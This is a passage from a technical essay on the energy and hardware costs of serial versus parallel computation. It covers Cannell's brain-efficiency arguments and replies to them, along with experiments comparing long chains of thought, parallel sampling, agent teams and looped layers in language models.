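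How much more energy a serial operation uses depends on the parallel hardware it is compared with. Compared with a smaller, slower core of the same general kind, a fast core's design multiplies the energy by between 1.1 (the Core Duo) and 4.8 (the Pentium 4), and running at full speed instead of half doubles it again, for a total factor of about 2 to 10. A serial operation uses 250 picojoules on the A-15 and 1,600 on the Xeon, about 8 to 50 times the 31.5 picojoules a GPU uses when running ordinary instructions. A GPU multiplying matrices uses 0.7 picojoules per operation at its peak rate and 2.1 at a third of that rate, which is often all that real programs reach, so a serial operation uses roughly 100 to 2,000 times as much.

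The CPU figures behind that range are old, but a rough estimate for a current chip falls inside it. A sixteen-core Zen 5 processor rated at 170 watts has about 10 watts per core. At 5 GHz and two instructions per cycle, each instruction uses about a nanojoule, roughly 500 to 1,400 times the energy of an operation on the H100. A pure chain of dependent instructions can use even more energy per instruction, because much of the core stays powered while it waits.

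Counting transistors instead of energy gives a similar answer. A Zen 5 core with its share of the cache has about a billion transistors and does 1.7 billion multiplications a second when each depends on the one before. The H100 does about 3,700 times as many per transistor. But the H100's multiplications are 16-bit and the core's are 64-bit, and the school method splits a 64-bit multiplication into sixteen 16-bit ones, so the adjusted ratio is a few hundred. The gap is smaller for the Fourier transform, an older and less specialised task. Slides from Stanford (2025) cite measurements from 2010 in which GPU cores used silicon only five to seven times as efficiently as CPU cores.

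Most of the high ratio comes from the CPU's flexibility rather than from running steps in order. A CPU has to be ready for any instruction at any time, so it uses energy on fetching, decoding and prediction, which a circuit for one fixed chain of steps doesn't need. Dally, Turakhia and Han built such a circuit for the gene program. It used 3.1 picojoules per pass instead of 81 nanojoules, 26,000 times less, even though its manufacturing process was three generations older. Their chip was efficient because it was specialised, and it got most of its speed from running 4,096 copies of the circuit side by side. If somebody knew which serial steps general intelligence needed, a specialised chip might run them with little overhead, perhaps the factor of 2 to 10 for running fast. Nobody does, and a coprocessor for reasoning and planning in general would have to be flexible.

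A serial shortcut is cheaper only if it cuts the number of operations by a factor larger than the price ratio. The search for a name among a million took 20 comparisons in sequence, 75 in five parallel rounds, 2,046 in two rounds, or a million in one. If a serial comparison costs ten times as much as a parallel one, the 20-step search is cheaper than the two-round search but more expensive than the five-round one. At a ratio of 100 it is only slightly cheaper than the two-round search, and at 2,000 it is cheaper only than the one-round search.

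## Whether memory and energy costs favour slow, parallel hardware

Counting operations also makes serial machines look more efficient than they are, because it treats a memory lookup as a single step however large the memory is. On a real machine, a lookup takes longer and uses more energy the farther away the data is. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes this the main physical objection to the cost argument. It argues that a machine with as much memory as a person has does best with slow processing units spread throughout that memory, which is roughly how a brain is built.

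### The price of distance

A wire twice as long takes twice as long to carry a signal. In *Memory*, a lecture for engineering students, DeHon (2024) says that crossing a modern chip takes tens of nanoseconds and reaching data outside it takes hundreds.

Chips are flat because heat has to escape from them, so the width of a memory grows with the square root of the number of bits. A memory that holds a hundred times as much is ten times as wide, and an average trip across it takes ten times as long and uses ten times the wire energy. Cannell estimates that moving one bit by one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules at ordinary voltages. Moving two 32-bit numbers ten millimetres therefore takes 64 picojoules, 640 times the energy Horowitz's table gives for adding them.

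The search for a name among a million shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the names fill a square memory with a thousand names on each side. A serial processor in one corner fetches twenty names, each from about a thousand name-widths away on average. A parallel machine can have a comparison circuit beside every name and send the wanted name out to them. In the two-round version, the wanted name first goes to 1,023 places spread evenly over the memory and then to one block of 1,023 neighbours. Rough totals are:

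| Rounds | Comparisons | Distance that names travel (name-widths) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 2,046 | 35,000 |
| 1 | about 1 million | about 1 million |

The serial search needs a hundredth as many comparisons as the two-round search, but more than half as much wire. The one-round search needs 50,000 times as many comparisons as the serial search, but only 50 times as much wire. If wires use most of the energy, distance removes most of what the serial method saves, though in this example the serial method never uses more energy than the parallel ones. The parallel versions also need a million comparison circuits, most of which sit idle in the two-round search. Cannell makes the stronger claim that the physical advantages of parallel machines "completely dominate" the savings of serial algorithms, but whether they do depends on the task.

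### Three ways to arrange memory and processors

Cannell compares three idealised machines. A purely serial one carries out one instruction at a time and fetches its data from a separate memory. If every step needs data from a random place in a memory ten centimetres wide, the machine can't take more than a few billion steps a second, however good its parts are, because light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross that distance.

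A parallel machine with separate memory, such as a GPU, has thousands of arithmetic units that can all work at once on data they already hold, but fetching new data is harder. If engineers halve the size of a chip's features, four times as many transistors fit in the same area but only twice as many wires fit along its edge, so the chip's capacity for arithmetic grows faster than its supply of data.

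The third machine computes where it stores its data, as a synapse does. Cannell illustrates the advantage with a brain-sized neural network, whose connection strengths take up about 10¹⁵ bits. On a GPU, the memory is about three centimetres from the arithmetic units, so moving all the connection strengths once takes about 3 kilojoules, and doing so a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain leaves the connection strengths where they are and moves only the neurons' outputs, which Cannell estimates to be 10,000 times less data. Moving those outputs over the same wires would take 30 watts. Even so, brains devote a lot of resources to communication, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites their large volume of white matter, the long-distance wiring, as evidence.

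According to Cannell, an ideal parallel device ten centimetres square could be about 10¹⁶ times as fast as an ideal serial device of the same size. A square of that size has room for 10¹⁶ elements one nanometre across, and the parallel device can use all of them at once. But at the 1 electronvolt per switch that Cannell considers reliable, switching them all three billion times a second would release about 5 megawatts of heat from that area. The gap between existing chips is much smaller. An H100 does about 600,000 times as many operations a second as one Zen 5 core running a chain of dependent multiplications, a ratio about 10¹⁰ times smaller than Cannell's. Cannell's figure also compares speed rather than energy efficiency, and a machine that does 10¹⁶ times as much work may use 10¹⁶ times as much energy.

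Computing inside memory has been hard to put into practice. In lecture notes from MIT, Sze and Emer explain that each memory cell typically holds only one to four bits, so an 8-bit connection strength needs several cells. The circuits around the cells, including the converters between digital and analog signals, can take up more than half of the design, and the resistance and capacitance of the wires limit the size of the cell array. A simpler approach is to put ordinary fast memory on the same chip as the processor. Qualcomm (2026), which is promoting a rival design, concedes that such chips are formidable for parts of a language model when they serve few users at a time. But little of this memory fits on one chip, so a large model must be spread across many chips.

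### A small fast memory or a large slow one

Slides from Stanford (2026) give a memory's power per unit area as the number of bits read at once, times the clock rate, times the energy per bit, divided by the area. At a fixed energy per bit, reading a thousand bits a billion times a second takes the same power as reading a million bits a million times a second.

Cannell applies the same trade-off to whole brains. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Cannell takes the brain's power to be 10 watts, half the usual figure. A copy of the brain in equally efficient hardware would need a thousand times the power to run a thousand times as fast. A designer restricted to 10 watts would instead have to make the network a thousandth of the size:

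| Clock rate | Power for a brain-sized network | Memory of a network that runs on 10 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 10 watts | 125 terabytes |
| 1 MHz | 10 kilowatts | 125 gigabytes |
| 1 GHz | 10 megawatts | 125 megabytes |

The last column follows from Cannell's figure of 10¹⁵ bits for the brain. Cannell thinks that evolution produced the large, slow option. According to the formula for transistors, a circuit at the brain's very low voltages, under a tenth of a volt, could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons do. Something other than voltage must therefore keep the brain slow, and Cannell thinks it is energy.

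The table shows how available power limits speed, but thinking faster doesn't in itself take more energy for the same amount of thought. A 10-megawatt copy running a million times as fast as a brain would do in one second what takes the brain eleven and a half days, and both would use 10 megajoules. In practice, though, fast chips use about 2 to 10 times as much energy per operation as slow ones.

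The table also assumes that the whole network is as active at every step as a brain is. A serial program usually reads only a few numbers at each step, and the rest of its memory uses little energy beyond what is needed to move data the extra distance it adds. A program like Byrnes's sine calculation needs only a small memory.

The designer can also use different rows for different parts of the machine. If 99 per cent of the 10 watts goes to a large, slow network and 1 per cent to a fast coprocessor, then by Cannell's scaling the network shrinks by 1 per cent and the coprocessor can have 1.25 megabytes of memory running at 1 GHz. That is enough memory for a substantial program, but far too little to hold most of what a person knows.

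Cannell prefers the large memory mainly because a learning machine has to store at least what it has observed. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, roughly what the synapses can hold, and doubts that the match is a coincidence. Zheng and Meister's figure of about 5 gigabytes for genes and a lifetime's learning suggests a much smaller need. On 10 watts, a network of that size could run 25,000 times as fast as a brain. General intelligence may need well over 5 gigabytes, but nobody has shown that it needs close to 125 terabytes.

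### More power than a skull allows

A data centre can supply far more than 10 watts. The 10 megawatts that Cannell's fastest brain would need is about half of what the Frontier supercomputer used. According to a comment on Cannell's later post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". The commenter Vaniver wrote that birds may fly farther per calorie, but jets are faster and carry passengers.

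Cannell regards heat as a further obstacle, because a brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would become hotter than the surface of the sun. That calculation assumes the object could cool only by radiation. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts. Pipes that size would fill a ten-centimetre cube and leave no room for the machine, but pipes with a tenth of that cross-section would still remove 40 megawatts. A designer could also spread the machine out, though that would require longer wires.

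Electricity is also cheap compared with human labour. A reply in the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a machine as capable as a person could use a thousand times the brain's power and still cost less to run than the minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost two dollars an hour. Cannell largely agreed, and said that the supply of GPUs was by far the tighter limit. But Cannell added that energy matters a great deal for robots, and that the world's power output, which Cannell put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. Energy therefore limits how many of these machines the world can run more than it limits whether anyone can afford the first.

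Hardware usually costs more than the electricity it uses. An H100 that runs at 700 watts for five years consumes about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, worth roughly $3,100 at the same price, while the chip has sold for around ten times that. If hardware is the main expense, speed has an advantage that Cannell's trade-off leaves out, because it can reduce the amount of memory needed. Ten megawatts could run either one brain-sized network at a million times the brain's speed or a million such networks at the brain's speed. The total amount of thinking is the same, but the slow option needs up to a million times as much memory. Nobody can yet build 125 terabytes of memory that works at 1 GHz, so the saving is hypothetical for now.

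A brain-sized network is expensive to run on existing chips because of the memory it needs. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that an H100 performs about as many operations a second as a brain for 30 times the power. But the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the brain's synapses would take up about 100 terabytes. Holding them takes 1,250 H100s, which together use 875 kilowatts. A single copy of the network would need all of that power, but Cannell notes that about a thousand GPUs could run a thousand copies at once, which brings the power down to roughly a kilowatt per copy.

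### How close brains are to physical limits

Cannell also claims that the brain is nearly as efficient as physics permits. If so, no machine could do the same work with much less energy. The usual yardstick is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. This is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or just under 0.02 electronvolts.

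Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because neurons pump thousands of ions in and out along every stretch of fibre each time they fire. He listed the brain's parallelism as a further source of inefficiency. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth", since a synapse does much more than flip one bit. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts it during learning.

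Their energy estimates are closer than this exchange suggests. Cannell's method gives about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit analog multiplication, which is about 320,000 times the Landauer limit for a single bit. They dispute how much of that energy the task requires. By Cannell's figures, the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its wiring needs a similar amount, so a 10-watt brain is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

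In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the forum user DaemonicSigil disputed the supposed minimum. Cannell had allowed up to 1 electronvolt per bit for reliability, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Designers can also use digital rather than analog multiplication, for which the thermodynamic minimum is only about 0.32 electronvolts for two 8-bit numbers. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. Cannell responded that these savings depend on reversible computing, an exotic technology that almost nobody is working on, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. This concession matters much more for what future machines could do than for what anyone can build soon. An H100 uses about 1.5 million electronvolts per 8-bit operation, based on its total power.

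Byrnes discussed the energy lost in chip wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about (500/0.7)², or half a million, times more energy than they have to. Closing that gap would take something like a tiny voltage converter for every transistor, or a new kind of switch. Byrnes considered this very hard but not impossible, and had little hope of seeing it in commercial chips.

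In a contest entry, the user spxtr compared Cannell's limit with the performance of a commercially available rigid coaxial cable. A hundred metres of the cable, fed with one watt at 5 GHz, loses 906 milliwatts as heat and can carry up to about 160 billion bits a second. That is around 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had given 10 as the theoretical minimum. The cable is thicker than a thumb, so it is no use inside a chip, but it shows that the minimum is not a law of physics. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, called the physical model behind the limit "likely invalid" but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

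Published figures for neurons are much closer to Yudkowsky's estimate than to the limit. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, gives about 10⁵ *kT* for sending one bit through a synapse and about 5 × 10⁶ *kT* for a synapse to learn one bit, or roughly 140,000 and 7 million times the Landauer limit. The review *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) cites a measurement in blowflies of about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each bit of visual information. Each molecule releases about 20 *kT*, so this comes to 2 × 10⁵ *kT*, in good agreement with Karbowski. (The review also gives the cost as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, but that is about sixty times what 10,000 molecules release.)

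Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, conclude instead that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. They compare the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication with a theoretical minimum of 2.37 watts. That minimum implies that the brain erases about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second, or nine billion per neuron, whereas Zheng and Meister estimate that a neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits a second. Ma and Guo's figure comes from a model in which the exact timing of spikes stores vast amounts of information, and they call their minimum a rough reference, so their result is weak evidence that the brain is near any limit.

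Brains may still be very efficient for machines made of cells. Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015), in *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, worked with brain slices and electronically varied the size of the current produced by a synapse that relays signals from the eye towards the cortex. A larger current than normal carried more information, but the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy. A follow-up, *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (2019), suggests that the brain may favour energy efficiency at the expense of computing power. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that the fibres connecting neurons may already be about as thin as they can be. The brain seems to be a good design for its materials and tight energy budget, but chip designers work with different materials and a different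 budget.

### The objection without the limits

Cannell's case against serial machines requires only that moving data takes a lot of energy in the chips people actually make, which Byrnes doesn't dispute. It doesn't require the brain to operate near physical limits. Byrnes's estimate for ordinary wires, based on their capacitance and voltage, is in the same range as Cannell's, and spxtr puts typical chip wires at 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The 3 kilojoules for each pass over a brain-sized network is therefore a fair estimate for today's designs, even if Cannell is wrong about why wires use so much energy.

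Delay would be a problem even with perfect wires, because no signal travels faster than light. Wires that used less energy would let a designer read a large memory more often on the same power, but they would not shorten the distance signals must travel to reach its far side.

The claim that cheap intelligence has to be brain-like is much weaker without the limits. It also depends on the algorithm, because Cannell's figures give the energy for a certain number of operations on a certain amount of memory, and a better algorithm might need less of both. Cannell argues that the brain's circuits are efficient, mainly because they recognise images in close to the fewest possible steps. But a circuit with the fewest steps can use far more operations than a deeper one, as the two-level parity circuits do, so this is not evidence that the brain uses few operations in total.

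A machine that does everything serially over a brain-sized memory looks unworkable on these figures. For Byrnes's small coprocessor, speed and energy use depend on where its data is stored. If the data fits in a cache, a serial step takes a few cycles and about a nanojoule. If each step has to wait 200 nanoseconds for a number from outside the chip, the coprocessor manages five million steps a second, which is still 5,000 times Luo's ceiling for the brain. But a core that draws 10 watts while it waits uses 2 microjoules per step, nearly all of it during the wait. That is about 2,000 times as much energy as a step with cached data.

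## Sequential and parallel computation in language models

Language models are the best available test of the cost argument's last premise, that much of general intelligence consists of tasks with deep algorithms that need little computation. They handle a wide range of mental tasks, and researchers can change their depth and width separately to see which change helps more for the same amount of computation.

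### Depth from layers and depth from text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position gather information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

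Many earlier language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory after each. Reading 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 updates in order. A transformer with 100 layers works on all 10,000 positions at once, so its longest chain of sequential steps is 100 layers. During training, the whole text is already available, so the model can predict every token in a single pass. This involves an enormous number of independent multiplications, the kind of work GPUs do most efficiently.

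However, the design has a fixed depth. A model with 100 layers applies all 100 in sequence to choose its next token, whether the question is easy or hard. A single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow threshold circuits can solve.

Chain of thought gets around this limit. After choosing a token, the model adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again, so the first layer of each pass depends on the last layer of the pass before. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens before answering goes through a million layer steps in sequence. At 100 neural steps a second, a brain would take nearly three hours to go through as many.

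Little information moves from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each new token carries at most 17 bits. The model also keeps the numbers it computed at earlier positions, but each layer can use only those from the layer below, so a result from the upper layers can reach the lower layers of the next pass only as text.

### What theory predicts

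In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal described a "parallelism tradeoff". As Liu and colleagues summarise it, any model design that parallelises as well as a transformer must fail on inherently serial problems. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that chain of thought removes this limit. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) states that their result implies a transformer with a chain of polynomial length can run any polynomial-time algorithm.

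The circuit value problem shows why this is plausible. A model can evaluate a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. For each gate, it looks up two earlier tokens and applies AND or OR, which takes very little depth. With a million tokens, it can evaluate a million gates, however deep the circuit is.

The proof shows that suitable values exist for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't account for the amount of computation required. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses the standard estimate of about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to evaluate a million gates, though an ordinary processor core can evaluate them in a few milliseconds. A chain of thought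 uses far more computation than such simple steps require. A model that writes a program and runs it on a processor avoids most of that computation, and the model and processor together form a version of Byrnes's mixed machine.

Liu and colleagues build on this theory in their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. In their Sudoku example, many easy puzzles can take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but a solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while the squares of a hard one depend on each other.

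They list four kinds of inherently serial problems: cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering. For moving bodies, they rely on a 1982 design for a computer made of billiard balls, in which collisions act as logic gates. Predicting where such balls end up can be as hard as running any program. That rules out a general shortcut, assuming that NC ≠ P, but most real scenes are not built to compute anything. For mathematics, they note that school word problems form chains of arithmetic, and that evaluating such chains in general is P-complete. But P-completeness concerns how depth grows with the size of the problem, and a word problem with eight operations is at most eight steps deep.

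Some of their best evidence for the premise comes from sequential decisions. They reproduce results from a 2025 experiment on controlling simulated robots. On a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although it had only about a hundredth as many connections. But a brain can take eight steps in less than a tenth of a second, so the result shows an advantage for depth only in a range that brains can also reach.

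Running a network many times in a row does not always add useful depth. Diffusion models, common in image and video generation, start from random noise and remove it over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network is limited to TC⁰, the whole process can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many passes. Their proof builds on an earlier result that the error shrinks in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *T* is the number of passes and *d* measures how complex the output is. For an output of fixed complexity, a fixed number of passes therefore gets close enough to the final answer, and later passes only refine it. In the experiments they cite, image quality stopped improving at about 300 passes, and a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The theorem does not apply if the output grows more complex with the problem, or if the network is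 badly trained or has a different training objective.

The hypothesis also has a limit for very hard problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when a problem takes more than polynomial time, the total amount of computation matters more than its order.

### One long chain or many short ones

Researchers compare sequential and parallel computation by giving a model a fixed number of tokens and varying how it uses them. In parallel sampling, the model answers the same question several times independently, and the final answer is either the most common one or the one a checker rates best. In sequential scaling, the model writes one longer chain of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to lengthen the chain, which is to block the token that ends the model's thinking and add the word "Wait".

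Mirtaheri and colleagues designed a task on which one long chain of thought should have the greatest advantage. Each puzzle contains two separate copies of a maze, and the model must work out which of two exits connects to the starting point. The maze has junctions with a short path, a long path and a dead end. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on different kinds of worked solution. On the hardest mazes, a model trained on full searches, including wrong turns, always found a valid route. A model trained on direct paths found one 11 per cent of the time, and a model trained on shortest paths never did.

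A short chain fails because it has to guess correctly at every junction. By their formula, the chance of guessing the whole shortest path in the hardest mazes is 1 in 768. An even chance of one success would take about 530 independent attempts, whereas a full search visits at most a few dozen points. They prove that the gap grows exponentially with the number of junctions, but only in a simplified model where each step looks up the neighbours of a point already seen. In that model, a chain above a certain length almost always succeeds, while one less than three-quarters as long does little better than chance. Three language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and voting helped little until the chains were that long.

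Yet a parallel machine can find out whether two points in a maze are connected in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the maze's size, using methods related to pointer jumping, so the problem is not inherently serial. The exponential gap is between one chain and many isolated chains, which cannot exchange partial results as neurons do and as the people with telephones did on the trail of clues. Experiments of this kind compare serial computation with a weak form of parallel computation, so they make depth look better than it would in a comparison with a brain.

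Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, ran the comparison on ordinary benchmarks with five open models. In the sequential version, the model saw its earlier attempts and tried to improve on them. In the parallel version, it made the same number of attempts independently and then voted. The sequential version won in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, the scores on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) were:

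| Model | AIME, sequential | AIME, parallel | GPQA, sequential | GPQA, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of the difference. Hard competition problems can require far more tokens than that. Each parallel attempt had to finish within the limit, while the sequential version could continue from unfinished work. On the science questions, where shorter reasoning is often enough, the gap was three points or less for four of the five models.

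Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, found the opposite with longer chains. They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per chain. A single chain soon stopped improving, and voting over several chains did better with the same total number of tokens. They attribute the plateau to "tunnel vision", meaning that the model struggles to recover from a bad start. When they made it continue from the opening of a failed solution, its accuracy fell as that opening got longer, even though it had plenty of tokens left.

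Both results make sense if a chain must reach a certain length before extra attempts become worthwhile. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the same pattern in their mazes, where parallel sampling became the better use of compute once the chains were long enough. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that accuracy at a fixed budget varies substantially with how the tokens are split between the length and number of chains. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that the best strategy depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget.

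*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a condition for when the better choice switches between one long chain of thought and voting over many short ones. In its example, a model that thinks for *b* units fails with probability 0.08 + 0.22*e*⁻ᵇ, so its failure rate is 16 per cent after one unit and approaches 8 per cent with unlimited thinking. Voting over many one-unit samples removes independent mistakes but not those that all samples share. If the correlation between samples is 0.2, shared failures come to 0.2 × 16, or about 3 per cent, so voting fails less often. If the correlation is 0.5, they come to just over 8 per cent, and the single long chain fails less often.

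Parallel sampling becomes inefficient on problems that a model rarely solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that after the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices in a row, each with a 50% chance of being right. Independent attempts would succeed once in 1,024 tries on average, while a sequential attempt that detects each mistake immediately and retries would need about twenty choices in total. This advantage depends on detecting the mistakes, which the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

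Long chains of thought also work better for tasks carried out one step after another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 12B on long sequences of such steps. Voting over many short answers helped slightly, but far less than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model produces several chains for the same question, the shortest tend to be the most accurate, by up to 34.5 percentage points over the longest. This doesn't show that length causes errors, because a chain that goes wrong early may continue for a long time, while one that finds the right approach can stop. The number of tokens a model writes is therefore a poor measure of how much depth the problem needs.

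### Teams of agents

A team of agents is a less isolated form of parallel computation. Each agent is a separate run of a language model, and the agents send each other messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens. They used four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Average accuracy for the single agent and four of the teams was:

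| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Parallel roles | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning. At 1,000 the single agent is clearly ahead, and at 10,000 three of the parallel teams have nearly caught up. The team whose agents work in sequence is the only one that never catches up. Its procedure is as serial as the single agent's, so a lack of serial steps cannot explain its low score. Tran and Kiela attribute losses like this to the messages. A message is computed from what the sender has read and thought, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the sender already had, and it usually contains less. The sequential team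 pulled ahead, however, when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the text with random ones, perhaps because breaking the job into stages helped filter out the noise.

The effect of a team varies much more across practical tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs with matched computation. The best team scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On a planning game, where each move limits the next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. This is the pattern expected from the distinction between wide and deep work. Other factors also matter, since teams tended to do worse on tasks with many software tools and on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45 per cent.

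### Running the same layers again

Chain of thought passes intermediate results through text, which limits how much information they can carry. A *looped* or recurrent-depth model avoids this by running the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and runs its recurrent layers 32 times, and the largest Ouro model has 2.6 billion and loops four times. Looping saves memory, but each loop takes as much arithmetic as a set of new layers would. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that Huginn should be compared with an ordinary model of about 112 billion parameters, and the Ouro model with one of about 10.4 billion.

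Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 small models to measure how well repeating layers substitutes for adding separate ones. In their main experiment every model was 20 layers deep, but some reached that depth by repeating layers. They found that running a block of layers *r* times is equivalent to having about *r*⁰·⁴⁶ separate blocks, so four runs are equivalent to 1.9 blocks and eight runs to 2.6. A model with 410 million parameters that ran a block four times predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

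Depth was the same throughout, so this experiment measures the value of more distinct parameters, not of depth. Parameters store a model's knowledge, and much of predicting text depends on knowledge. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models. They also cite earlier comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary ones on reasoning. If those results hold up, they support the cost argument for reasoning but count against it for knowledge.

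Gao and colleagues report that a looped model outperformed an ordinary one given the same training time. Their looped model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and runs each of its 27 layers twice, while the ordinary model has 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. Loopie performed worse at first but overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens of training. Loopie did about 42 per cent more arithmetic per token, but training took no longer because storing fewer layers freed memory, which let each GPU process twice as many examples at once. Part of Loopie's success therefore comes from better parallel use of the hardware. In their tests, the benefit of adding more loops shrank quickly after the second.

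Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, returns to recurrent networks, which update a memory step by step. He calls a design "recurrence-complete" if it can represent any rule for computing the next state from the previous ones. Such a design cannot process all the steps of a sequence at once, because in general each state can be computed only after the one before it. Transformers are not recurrence-complete, and neither are newer designs such as Mamba that drop this dependence to make training faster. Keiblinger argues that a software agent needs true recurrence to keep track of a long session, because its screen shows only part of the computer's state and many commands change parts that aren't shown.

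One of his tests is a program whose instructions can skip ahead, so nobody can tell whether an instruction will run until the earlier ones have finished. A single-layer recurrent network handled much longer programs than transformers or Mamba did. He then combined a transformer that reads each screen with a recurrent network that connects the screens, and trained it on editing sessions reconstructed from software projects. With the number of parameters fixed, prediction error fell steadily as the training sequences got longer. The time per training step rose in proportion to sequence length, but the runs with longer sequences eventually reached lower error than the others for the same total training time. This is evidence that serial training can be worth the extra time, though lower prediction error on recorded sessions does not show that the model can do the work well.

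### Wide steps in long chains

Each step of a chain of thought is itself a huge parallel computation. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 10,000 tokens. If it has 100 layers, it does this work in a million sequential layer steps, averaging two billion operations each. The operations within a layer step can't all run at once, because some of them are long sums. If each layer step takes a hundred elementary steps in sequence, the model still does about 20 million operations at a time.

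In 20 seconds, a brain that receives 10¹⁴ spikes a second handles 2 × 10¹⁵ spikes in about 2,000 neural steps. To perform that many multiplications, the model takes 500 times as many steps and does a five-hundredth as many operations in each. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a spike and a multiplication are not equivalent. But it suggests that a reasoning language model is much more serial than a brain, though still extremely parallel compared with a processor that does one thing at a time.

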